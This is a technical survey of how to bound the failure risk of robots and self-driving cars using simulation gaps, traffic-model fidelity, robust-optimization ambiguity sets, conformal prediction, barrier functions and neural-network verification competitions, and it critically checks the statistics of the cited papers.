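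In one test, a wheeled robot had to cross a small area without touching obstacles. A controller based only on the mathematical model hit an obstacle in the simulator, while one that allowed for the gap between the model and the simulator reached the target. Gathering the data and training the network took about a day and a half. The resulting bound is loose. In one direction, the network's output stayed below 0.11 distance units, but the term with L₁ adds another 0.17. The certified error can therefore reach about 0.28 in a single step, which is almost as large as the 0.3 that the robot can move per step in the model.

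*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* extends the method to simulators with random behaviour. The extended method runs the simulator many times from each grid point (1,000 in the main example) and bounds the difference between the model and the simulator's average behaviour. Besides smoothness, it assumes a known limit on the variance. A small wheeled robot using a controller from the earlier, non-random method collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point, and in none of 1,000 runs using the new controller. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours.

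The paper gives a 95.95% guarantee that the robot's average path reaches the target and avoids the obstacles. However, individual runs can collide when the average path is safe, and they can be safe when the average path is not. For example, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time has an average path straight through it. The proof also limits the chance of error for only one state and one command at a time, whereas a path passes through many states. Putting the stated variances, margins and number of runs into the paper's own formula gives about 57% instead of 95.95%, so either there is a misprint or the guarantee is much weaker than stated. The 1,000 runs without a collision are better evidence, and they show at 95% confidence that the collision rate from their starting point is below 0.3%.

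Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a robot rolling across a flat floor. It is much less plausible for a gripper pushing items into a crowded bin, where a box that would just slide in can get stuck if it is a tenth of a millimetre lower. The methods estimate the Lipschitz constants from a finite number of points and could miss a sudden jump in the outcome between them.

The grid also becomes unmanageable for more complicated machines. Describing an item's position and orientation takes six numbers, and testing 100 values of each gives a trillion combinations, even without varying the item's shape or the clutter around it. A physical grid would be harder still, since somebody would have to put the real robot in each state. Both papers leave measuring the gap on real machines to future work.

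### How the gap varies between conditions

An average gap can hide a few conditions in which the simulator is badly wrong. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, estimate how the gap is spread across conditions. In the warehouse, a condition might be one type of product, which both robots stow many times. The tester chooses a measure of the gap, such as the squared difference between the real and simulated average results. The method then has three steps:

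1. For each condition, calculate a confidence interval for the real average.
2. Find the value in that interval that is furthest from the simulated average, and record the gap at that value.
3. Sort the recorded gaps and read off a percentile.

Some of the intervals will miss the real average, so the tester must use a slightly higher percentile than the target. If the intervals have an average confidence of 87%, the limit for 90% of conditions is the 91.3rd percentile of the recorded gaps. A new condition is then guaranteed to have a gap below this limit with a probability of at least 90%, minus a correction for the limited number of conditions. This guarantee assumes that the conditions are a random, independent sample of those that matter.

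It also requires more than one physical trial per condition. Lin and colleagues explain why with an example equivalent to tossing coins. If someone tosses each coin in a bag once and half land heads, the coins may all be fair, or half may always land heads and the other half always tails. Only repeated tosses of the same coin can distinguish these cases.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on four language models that imitated people answering 235 questions from the World Values Survey. Each question had 200 simulated answers and roughly 450 to 500 human answers. GPT-4o had the most consistent gap between simulated and human answers, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 were much further off on their worst questions. The large human dataset also let the researchers compare their limits with nearly exact values. The limits were far too high with 50 human answers per question but became tighter with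 500 or more.

With 235 questions, the correction is about 10.5 percentage points, so a limit meant to hold for 90% of questions is guaranteed for only 79.5%. Reducing the correction to 10⁻⁴ would take about 240 million conditions. The engineers therefore cannot use the method to certify the warehouse robot, but they could use it to find which products to model better. They would have to compare something more informative than failures, such as where each item comes to rest, because 50 stows of a product will almost never include a failure that happens once in 10,000.

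### What studies of driving simulators compare

The largest body of research on whether simulators match reality is about self-driving cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards and found 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. About 76% try to reduce it, for example by making simulated camera images more realistic or by putting a real car among virtual traffic. The other 56 only measure it.

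Most studies do check their work in some way. 132 directly compare simulated results with real ones, and only 16 have no substantive evaluation. But the comparisons are often about something other than safety:

| What the study measures | Number of studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or the car's path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
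| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |
| Pass or fail results, or how often a human takes over | 8 |

The 8 studies in the last row are among the 34 that report safety outcomes. Only 61 studies report more than one family of measurements, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour. A study that does not measure both of these cannot show whether a difference in the images changes how the car drives. A small difference in contrast may delay the car's detection of a pedestrian by half a second even when the simulated image looks almost perfect, while a crude image may have no effect on the car's decisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that even several kinds of measurement do not establish that a particular difference causes a wrong test result.

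Their count measures how often researchers report each kind of evidence, not how good the simulators are. It also leaves out unpublished comparisons by car companies, which may be much larger. But the published research offers little support for claiming that a car that passes in simulation would also pass on the road. It offers even less for a numerical limit on false confidence, which would need a very large number of matched results. A study with 1,000 matched drives and no disagreement would show, at 95% confidence, only that the two verdicts differ on fewer than 0.3% of drives, a limit about 6,000 times the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

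## Modelling the operating environment from field data

Matched trials show whether the simulated robot behaves like the real one in the same situation, but not how often each situation arises. A warehouse owner can look up the current mix of products in the inventory, but there is no such list for a city street, so engineers record real traffic and train a model to generate more like it. Flaws in this model cause the distribution-modelling error.

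### Learning traffic from recordings

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, modelled a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on these recordings. It takes the last two seconds of all the vehicles' movements and predicts a probability distribution for where they will go next. The simulator draws new positions from this distribution and feeds them back into the network, repeating this for up to an hour of simulated traffic.

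The recordings contain so few dangerous moments that the network alone made vehicles crash far too often. Yan and colleagues therefore added a filter. When the network predicts a collision, the simulator lets it happen with a certain probability, and otherwise another network steers the vehicles apart. To set this probability, they ran the simulation, compared its crash rate with the real one, scaled the probability by the ratio of the two rates, and repeated the process. They then adjusted the probability separately for each type of crash to match police reports.

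The researchers compared the model with real data on vehicle speeds, distances between vehicles, behaviour when giving way, near misses, and the rate, types and severity of crashes. The simulated rate was 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km and the real one was 1.21. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because the researchers had tuned it to match the real crash rate. The speeds, distances and near misses are better evidence, since the researchers did not set the filter to match them.

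A model could match all of these statistics and still be badly wrong about the risk. Suppose 1% of drivers go much too fast and 1% leave much too short a gap. If speed and gap are independent in the model, 1 driver in 10,000 does both. If in reality the fast drivers are the ones who leave short gaps, 1 driver in 100 does both. The dangerous combination is then 100 times as common in reality as in the model, even though speed and gap each have the same distribution in both.

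A model of one roundabout also doesn't describe other roads. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that the usual error bounds for machine learning assume that test and training data come from the same distribution. They suggest using a separate distribution for each setting, such as a Californian highway or an old Italian city, and a program that recognises which one applies.

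### Rare behaviour and the bell curve

Many traffic models assume that drivers' deviations from their expected behaviour follow a bell curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, using recordings of human-driven and self-driving cars from the US, Europe and China. They trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration a fifth of a second ahead, then measured how many standard deviations the actual acceleration was from the predicted mean. If the deviations followed a bell curve, about 6 in 10 million would exceed five standard deviations. In the recordings, deviations that large were on average 71,000 times as common.

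The researchers propose a shifted power law instead:

P(deviation larger than s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

Here a sets the scale, and k is a negative number that determines how slowly the tail thins out. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, typical values in the study, a deviation of ten standard deviations is about a seventh as likely as one of five. Under a bell curve, it would be about 4 × 10¹⁶ times less likely than one of five.

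The choice of curve had a large effect in simulation. Traffic with bell-curve deviations produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, whereas real drivers would have had about 70 over that distance. Traffic with power-law deviations had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 in reality. Chen and colleagues did not tune their model to crash data, so this comparison is a fairer test than the one at the roundabout. But the test statistic they report implies that the power-law simulation covered only about 1.3 million miles and contained about four crashes. The 95% interval would then be roughly 0.8 to 8 crashes per million miles.

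The factor of 71,000 is also suspicious because it implies that about 4% of accelerations were more than five standard deviations from the mean, which is the most any distribution can have. The network probably predicted standard deviations that were too small, which would explain part of the difference. The bell curve still looks like a bad choice for a safety proof. The power law is more conservative, but a good fit to the recorded deviations cannot confirm that it holds for more extreme ones.

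### Tuning a model to the crash rate

The independent safety test that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026 relies on a traffic model of this kind. They acknowledge that a model with realistic driving behaviour may still have the wrong crash rate, because the recordings contain few dangerous events. They therefore add human error by giving every simulated vehicle a small probability, at each time step, of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. This causes dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts.

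To tune the error probabilities, they assume that the crash rate is proportional to them:

simulated rate of crash type k = Σ A(k,i) × I(i)

A(k,i) is the contribution of error type i to crash type k, and I(i) is the factor by which the tuning changes that error's probability. A program picks factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the simulated rates as close as possible to the real ones. The researchers then rerun the simulation and repeat the adjustment, because the assumption "holds only locally". The tuned model of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on real roads in Michigan.

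Proportionality fails when a crash requires two mistakes at once, for example when one driver runs a red light and another doesn't look. Doubling both error probabilities then makes the crash four times as likely. This does little harm during tuning, because the crash rate is measured again in every round, but it would matter more in a proof. An engineer who knew each error probability to within a factor of two could not conclude that the crash rate was right to within a factor of two.

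A bigger problem is that the model is tuned to match human crash rates, while the certificate is about the self-driving car. Suppose half of all sideswipes happen because a driver changes lanes without looking, and the other half because a driver falls asleep and drifts. A model could attribute 90% to lane changes and 10% to drifting and still give the right number of sideswipes between human drivers. If the self-driving car avoids 99% of the lane-change crashes but only half of the drifting ones, its sideswipe rate would be about 6% of the human rate in the model but about 26% in reality.

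The real crash rate may also be the wrong target for this town, because it is an average for the whole state and Mcity has three roundabouts and six intersections with traffic lights. The crash rate per mile at the Ann Arbor roundabout is about 65 times that average, so real traffic on streets like Mcity's could crash much more often than the model's traffic does. Liu and colleagues had no real data to check the model's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

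### Measuring the distance between distributions

A proof needs a limit on the difference between the whole modelled distribution and the real one. Statisticians have several measures of this difference. For a real distribution P and a modelled distribution Q, with densities p and q, the total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no scenarios in common.

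The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the relative entropy mentioned earlier:

KL(P, Q) = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx

It becomes infinite if reality contains scenarios that have probability zero in the model.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how similar the scenarios are. Imagine each distribution as a heap of sand that someone has to reshape into the other. The 2-Wasserstein distance is

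W₂(P, Q) = min √(E‖X − Y‖²)

where X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them up. A model in which every car is 10 centimetres too far forward is close to reality by this measure, although its total variation distance from reality could be large.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo et al., 2026) gives a rare measurement of how closely a simulated mix of crashes matches the real one. Its program, CrashSim, generates crashes by steering simulated traffic towards patterns found in real crashes. The paper sorts crashes into five categories, such as lane-change and intersection conflicts. The total variation distance between the generated and real mixes was 0.093, which means that 9.3% of the generated crashes would have to change category to match the real proportions. Without the component that interprets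 the scene and picks a plausible type of crash, the distance was 0.281.

The distance between the full distributions must be at least 0.093, because sorting scenarios into categories can reduce the distance between them but not increase it. For example, the five categories do not show that simulated drivers spent 22% of the recorded run-up to a crash on an emergency response such as braking, compared with 32% in real crashes.

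### The worst case over an ambiguity set

An ambiguity set is a set of distributions assumed to contain the real one. A simple choice is every distribution within a total variation distance ε of the model. The highest risk in this set follows in two steps:

1. "The car crashes" is an event, and no event's probability can differ by more than ε between the model and reality. If R̂ is the car's risk in the model, its real risk is therefore at most R̂ + ε.
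2. This limit is attainable. Take probability ε away from harmless scenarios in the model and give it to a scenario in which the car crashes. The new distribution is still in the set, and its risk is exactly R̂ + ε.

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for any score, such as the cost of damage, on a finite list of scenarios. For small ε, the worst-case average is the modelled average plus ε times the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores.

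A certificate for the threshold θ therefore requires R̂ + ε < θ. For the self-driving car, ε must be below 5 × 10⁻⁷ even if the car never crashes in the model.

Establishing such a small distance takes a lot of data. Suppose the model is perfect except that it omits one event, such as a truck shedding its load, which happens on 1 real drive in 2 million and always makes the car crash. The argument that set a minimum number of physical trials also applies here. With fewer than 6 million recorded drives, a method that reliably accepts a perfect model would accept this flawed one too often for 95% confidence. Without further assumptions, validating the model therefore takes at least as many recorded drives as the zero-failure rule requires test drives of the car.

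Unlike test drives, these recordings can come from human drivers in ordinary cars, and engineers can reuse them for every new version of the software, as long as other road users don't react to the car. Today's collections are small for this purpose. Liu and colleagues fitted one of their driving scenarios to 11,701 recorded cut-ins. At 95% confidence, a kind of cut-in that never appears among them could still make up as many as 2.6 in every 10,000 cut-ins.

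Six million drives would be enough only if everything else in the model were already known to be right. Suppose it rains on 10% of drives. Measuring that share to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ takes about 1.4 trillion drives. If the model sorts drives into K categories and copies their observed frequencies, a standard bound on the number of drives it needs is

n = [(½√K + √(ln(1/δ)/2)) / ε]²

With 1,000 categories and 95% confidence, this is about 10¹⁵. Predicting crashes doesn't require knowing the frequency of rain this precisely. Total variation requires this precision because it treats all the error in the model as though it could turn into crashes.

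A Kullback–Leibler set works differently. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), checking the worst case over such a set is equivalent to checking the original model against a stricter limit. For a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the limits are:

| Largest allowed divergence | Highest modelled risk that still passes |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

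A divergence of 10⁻⁵ would be an extraordinarily good fit for a traffic model, but no simulation could confirm a risk as low as 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The set also excludes every scenario to which the model assigns zero probability, including the truck losing its load.

The survey describes another ambiguity set that includes such surprises, which limits KL(Q, P) instead of KL(P, Q). If Q consists of n recorded drives by the tested car, all without a crash, and the limit is ln(1/δ)/n, the worst-case risk is the largest q for which (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ δ. This is the zero-failure rule, so the ambiguity set gives the same answer as counting the car's own failures.

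Wasserstein sets seem better suited to physical quantities, because small measurement errors move scenarios only a short distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* (Ahn, Chen and Zheng, 2026) explains that the worst-case failure probability equals the modelled probability of an enlarged failure region, which includes every scenario within a certain distance of a failure.

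Suppose wind strength follows a bell curve in the model and the car leaves its lane when a gust is more than five standard deviations above the mean. The modelled risk is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold. If the model may be wrong by a 2-Wasserstein distance of up to 0.01 standard deviations, the worst-case risk is 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, over 300 times as high. This worst case leaves almost all gusts unchanged and raises the strongest harmless ones to just over the limit. Spreading the same error evenly, by making every gust 0.01 standard deviations stronger, would raise the risk by only about 5%.

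The worst case stays below the threshold only if the distance is at most 0.00003 standard deviations. Estimating even the average wind strength that precisely takes about a billion independent measurements. Ahn and colleagues also prove that as failures become rarer, the worst-case risk falls much more slowly than the modelled risk. Their simulation method calculates the worst case efficiently, but the analyst still has to choose the size of the set.

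Sets that fix only the mean and the standard deviation are even less helpful for rare failures. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) uses such a set to check neural networks without assuming a normal distribution. Under the worst distribution in the set, a single quantity such as wind strength is at least k standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/(1 + k²). Proving a failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ would therefore require the car to withstand gusts about 1,414 standard deviations above the mean.

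### Density ratios

He and colleagues propose estimating the density ratio instead of limiting the distance between distributions. If w(x) = p(x)/p̂(x) is the ratio of the real density to the modelled one, then

real risk = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx = ∫ f(x) w(x) p̂(x) dx = R̂ × (average of w over the modelled failures)

Importance sampling uses the same reweighting and requires the same condition, but here the weights are unknown. An error in the frequency of rain now matters only to the extent that rain is involved in failures.

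A limit on this ratio gives a multiplicative bound. If engineers can show that no failure is more than 10 times as likely in reality as in the model, they need about 60 million simulated drives without a crash. That is 10 times as many as they would need with a perfect model, but the extra drives are all simulated.

The usual way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell real scenarios from modelled ones. If it sees equal numbers of both and gives a scenario the probability s of being real, the estimated ratio is s/(1 − s). A score of 0.8 means that the scenario is four times as likely in reality. This works well for common scenarios. For rare ones, the table shows what a million recorded drives can establish if the model happens to be right:

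| Probability of the scenario in the model | Times seen in a million real drives | 95% upper bound on the density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1.7 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 300 |

A good driving system handles the common scenarios, so most of its failures lie in the lower rows, where the bound is loosest. A classifier may still report a precise ratio there, but only by extrapolating from safer scenarios. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) notes that most public driving logs, including nuScenes and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contain only safe driving. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) observes that self-driving fleets also record dangerous driving less often as the cars become safer.

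Records of crashes by human drivers can partly fill this gap. Police reports cover far more driving than any research project could record. Lu and colleagues learn risky movements from crash data and blend them with a model of normal driving, and CrashSim uses reconstructed crashes and national statistics. But these records overrepresent situations that humans handle badly. A situation that confuses only a self-driving car, such as a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement, may never appear in a police report. *The Case for Negative Data* also says it is unclear whether simulations built from written crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

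### Conformal prediction when the mix changes

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose the warehouse owner has recorded how far the gripper ended up from its predicted position in n past stows. If past and future stows come from the same distribution, the next error will be no larger than the kth smallest recorded error with probability at least 1 − α, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

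The method can also allow for a change in the stock if the density ratio w is known. Here w compares the new mix with the old one. Each past stow gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)]

where x_new is the next item. The owner adds up the weights of the past stows, starting with the smallest error, until they reach 1 − α. The error at which this happens is the new limit, and the guarantee is the same as before.

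Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded stows involved books, but books now make up 20% of the stock. Each book has a ratio of 4, and every other item has a ratio of about 0.84. When the next item is a book, the past weights add up to 99.6%, so the method cannot give a finite limit that holds with a higher probability. To reach 99.99%, the owner would need about 40,000 past stows, instead of about 10,000 if the stock had not changed.

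This guarantee is weaker than the certificate's. The probability 1 − α is an average over all the sets of past data the owner might have collected, with no separate confidence level. With 9,999 past stows and no change in stock, the limit for α = 10⁻⁴ is the largest recorded error, and there is a 37% chance that more than 1 in 10,000 future stows will exceed it. The limit covers only the gripper's error, so the owner needs another argument that errors within the limit never cause a failure.

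The formula assumes that only the mix of items has changed. If publishers switch to slippery covers, books behave differently and the old errors no longer apply. The weights must also be right. If the owner has to estimate them, the guaranteed probability falls by up to the total variation distance between the real mix and the mix the weights imply. A warehouse owner can keep this distance small by taking an inventory, but no such inventory exists for traffic.

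### Environments that react

All these methods assume that there is a real distribution to estimate, but that distribution can depend on the system being tested. Lu and colleagues point out that vehicles replayed from a recording follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Learned models avoid this problem because their vehicles respond to the tested car. But Yan and colleagues trained their model on ordinary traffic, and they acknowledge that people may drive differently around self-driving cars.

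He and colleagues divide the environment's variables into two kinds. Naturalistic variables, such as the weather, follow distributions that hardly depend on the system. Adversarial variables depend on it strongly, so the proof uses the worst behaviour that physics, laws or expert knowledge allow:

worst-case risk = max over permitted behaviours of E[f(x)]

The expectation is over the naturalistic variables, among which He and colleagues count the ordinary driving of other vehicles. Engineers can then learn this driving behaviour from recordings, but doing so assumes that drivers will not adapt to the new cars.

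The limits that a proof assumes on behaviour also need evidence. The real risk is at most the worst-case risk within those limits plus the probability that somebody breaks them. A proof that assumes other drivers obey the speed limit holds only if they break it on fewer than 1 drive in 2 million, and they break it far more often than that. Physical limits are safer to assume, but they can make the car overcautious.

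Suppose the car travels at 108 km/h behind another vehicle at the same speed, takes half a second to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². If the vehicle ahead can brake at no more than 8 m/s², a gap of 34 metres prevents a collision. If it can brake at 10 m/s², the car needs 45 metres. Other drivers may cut into the longer gap more often, so the cautious assumption could create situations missing from the recordings.

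Deliberate attackers are harder still to model. Someone who knows how to cause a failure that is rare in ordinary traffic can cause it repeatedly. If an attacker who always succeeds targets one drive in a million, the risk from attacks alone is 10⁻⁶ per drive, twice the car's threshold. Past traffic is a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, because they may become more common once someone publishes a method that works.

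The calculation must also account for what the attacker can see. Suppose one trick works only in fog, which occurs on 1% of drives, and another works only when the sun is low, on a different 2%. An attacker who has to choose a trick in advance succeeds on at most 2% of drives, but one who can see the conditions first succeeds on 3%. A proof that fixes the attacker's behaviour before averaging over the conditions would therefore understate the risk from the second attacker by a third.

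## Formal analysis of the system

A formal analysis calculates what a mathematical description of the system can do across a whole set of scenarios, including those that never came up in test runs or recordings. Engineers use it to obtain verified regions, where no sampling error arises. Because the proof is about the description, it holds for the real system only if the description leaves out nothing dangerous.

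### Sound abstractions

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system, and usually some others. If no behaviour in the abstraction leads to a failure, none in the real system does either. A failure in the abstraction is much less informative, because the real system might never behave that way.

Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper moves into a bin in five steps and must not travel more than 50 millimetres. Each step can be up to 1 millimetre longer or shorter than commanded. In a simulator with a perfect motor, steps of 10 millimetres are safe. The abstraction tracks the whole range of possible positions, which after five such steps runs from 45 to 55 millimetres, so the analysis rejects the plan. It accepts steps of 9 millimetres. If the engineers know less about the motor and must allow for errors of 2 millimetres, it accepts only 8. Knowing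 less about the motor therefore reduces how far the robot can reach, but it doesn't make the certificate false.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to err, where feasible, by overestimating the range of effects a system could have. The 1-millimetre limit is still a claim about a real motor, which could break it. If one step in a million exceeds the limit, five steps add at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk of a stow, nearly a third of the 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ left in the robot's error budget.

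### Invariant sets and barrier functions

The gripper's errors add up in this example because it never checks its position. Suppose that a sensor lets it halve its error at each step, while the motor adds up to 1 millimetre of new error, w:

next error = ½ × current error + w

If the error is at most 2 millimetres now, it is at most ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 millimetres after the next step, and the same holds after every later step. Errors of up to 2 millimetres therefore form an invariant set, meaning that the system never leaves the set once it is inside. A target 3 millimetres from the wall is therefore safe no matter how long the task takes.

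A barrier function extends the idea to random errors. It gives each state a number B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every failure. If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, then

P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(starting state) + c × T

This follows from Ville's inequality, which also limits the gambler's wealth in the betting method.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. Suppose the motor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, and the gripper hits the wall if its total error e reaches 3 millimetres in either direction. Starting from zero error, the true risk over 100 steps is about 2 in 100,000. The simple barrier B = e²/9 gives a bound of 278%, which is useless. The barrier B = exp(1.35 × (e² − 9)) gives about 6 in 10,000. Both proofs are correct, but if the threshold were 1 in 10,000, even the second would be too weak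 to show that this robot is safe.

For complicated machines, researchers train neural networks to act as barriers, and these can be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that try to prove or refute claims about neural networks. The contest included 12 trained safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three programs settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

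In another set of problems, the programs had to determine whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. The two best programs settled all 80 cases. However, the problems represented the drone with a second neural network trained to imitate its physics, so the proofs hold for that network and not necessarily for a real drone.

### Fitting a safe set to samples

When no program can check every state, engineers can use the scenario approach, which fits a set to random samples and bounds how often new outcomes will fall outside it. Suppose the warehouse owner records the gripper's final position relative to its target in N stows and finds the narrowest interval that contains all the results. This requires choosing two numbers, the interval's endpoints.

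Campi and Garatti proved a general rule for such problems in 2008. If the fitting problem is convex, which roughly means that it has no misleading local solutions, and involves d adjustable numbers, then

P(more than a fraction θ of future scenarios break the fitted limits) ≤ Σ C(N, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

At most d of the samples determine the solution, and the others act like fresh tests that it has passed. The owner needs enough samples to bring the right-hand side down to δ. A simpler formula that always gives enough is

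N ≥ (2/θ) × (d + ln(1/δ))

For θ = 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence, the exact rule gives these numbers:

| Adjustable numbers | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 47,000 |
| 10 | 157,000 |
| 20 | 279,000 |

The first row matches the zero-failure rule, and each further adjustable parameter requires as many extra samples as one more failure in a test would. A neural barrier has thousands of adjustable parameters, and training it isn't a convex problem. Freezing the trained barrier and testing it on 30,000 new samples requires less data.

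The engineers should also sample whole stows rather than individual states, because small failure rates per state can add up over a run. If a barrier's condition fails in 1 state in 10,000, a run of 100 steps could have up to a 1% chance of meeting such a state, even if it visits states in the same proportions as the samples.

### When transition probabilities are uncertain

Probabilistic model checking calculates the risk from a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, without any test runs. Engineers have to estimate those probabilities, so a careful analysis gives each one an interval and finds the highest risk the intervals allow.

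Suppose a stow takes 100 steps, and at each step the item is held, slipping or dropped. A held item starts to slip with a probability between 1 and 2 in 10,000. A slipping item drops with a probability between 0.5% and 1%, and otherwise the robot regains its grip. Let h(t) and s(t) be the highest possible risks of a drop within t steps, starting from held and from slipping. Both are zero when t = 0, and

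s(t + 1) = 0.01 + 0.99 × h(t)

h(t + 1) = 0.9998 × h(t) + 0.0002 × s(t)

Both lines use the upper end of the interval, because slipping is worse than being held and dropping is worse still. In larger models, the program ranks the possible next states at each step and gives the worst ones as much probability as the intervals allow.

| Steps left | Highest risk if held | Highest risk if slipping |
|---|---|---|
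| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 10 | 18 in a million | 1.002% |
| 100 | 198 in a million | 1.02% |

With the lower ends of the intervals, the risk of a stow is about 50 in a million. The threshold of 100 in a million lies between the two results, so the owner can't certify the robot yet.

Engineers can also use the model to find which measurements would help. If a slipping item drops at most 0.5% of the time, the highest risk falls to 99 in a million and the robot passes. Engineers could establish this drop rate with 99% confidence by provoking 919 slips without a drop in a test hall. Another 1,200 ordinary stows with 12 slips among them would confirm, also with 99% confidence, that slips are rare enough. Together, these roughly 2,100 trials would give 98% confidence overall, whereas plain counting needs 39,000 failure-free stows.

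The saving comes from assuming that only the current state matters and that provoked slips are like natural ones. If the engineers provoke slips with dry cardboard boxes but most natural slips involve heavy bottles, the real risk could be well above 99 in a million.

### What neural-network verifiers can prove

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output. Most verifiers push the whole set through the network one layer at a time, using a simple shape that contains every possible result. Suppose two neurons carry the same value x, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron outputs their difference. The difference is always 0, but a verifier that stores only the range of each neuron gives a range of −1 to 1.

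*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a better shape, the zonotope, which is a centre plus several directions, each multiplied by its own number ε between −1 and 1. If two neurons both equal 0.5 + 0.5ε, with the same ε, subtracting one from the other gives exactly 0. Zonotopes handle addition and multiplication by constants exactly, but between these operations most networks replace negative values with zero, which bends the shape, and a tool has to enclose the result in a larger one. The tool can remove the extra space by treating positive and negative values as separate cases, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

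The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never prove a false claim but fail to prove some true ones.

The size of this price is visible in the 2026 competition. One entrant was a deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds without splitting cases. On networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved all of them. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including these:

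| Network | Parameters | Question | Settled by the winner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable over a range of flight conditions? (186 cases) | 186 | Limit of 116 seconds each |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Can small changes to the pixels alter the label? (200 cases) | 177 | Limit of 100 seconds each |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The same, changing anything from one pixel to the whole image (18 cases) | 18 | 9 to 26 seconds for 15 cases, about 18 minutes for the other 3 |
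| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same, changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range (200 cases) | 123 | Limit of 100 seconds each |

The field is growing quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. Claude, an AI model, wrote the tool that came second in 2026, working with two researchers over two months. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, thought formal verification was unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons, and argued for statistical guarantees instead. The VGGNet16 result weakens their argument about size. The much smaller transformers were harder to verify, so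 the type of calculation and the size of the input set evidently matter as well.

The tool ACT reported proving all 200 transformer cases in about a second each. This is weak evidence, because the designers had already removed the images for which they found counterexamples, so a tool that always output "safe" would have looked just as good. On another set of problems, ACT received penalties on 7 of the 8 properties that other tools had refuted.

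Proofs about image classifiers also contribute little to a safety certificate. Each proof covers only tiny changes to one stored picture, and the next picture from a real camera will differ from it by far more than 1/255 in most pixels. The probability that a camera picture falls in the verified region is therefore close to zero. The aircraft proofs are more useful because they cover ranges of flight conditions, described by five numbers.

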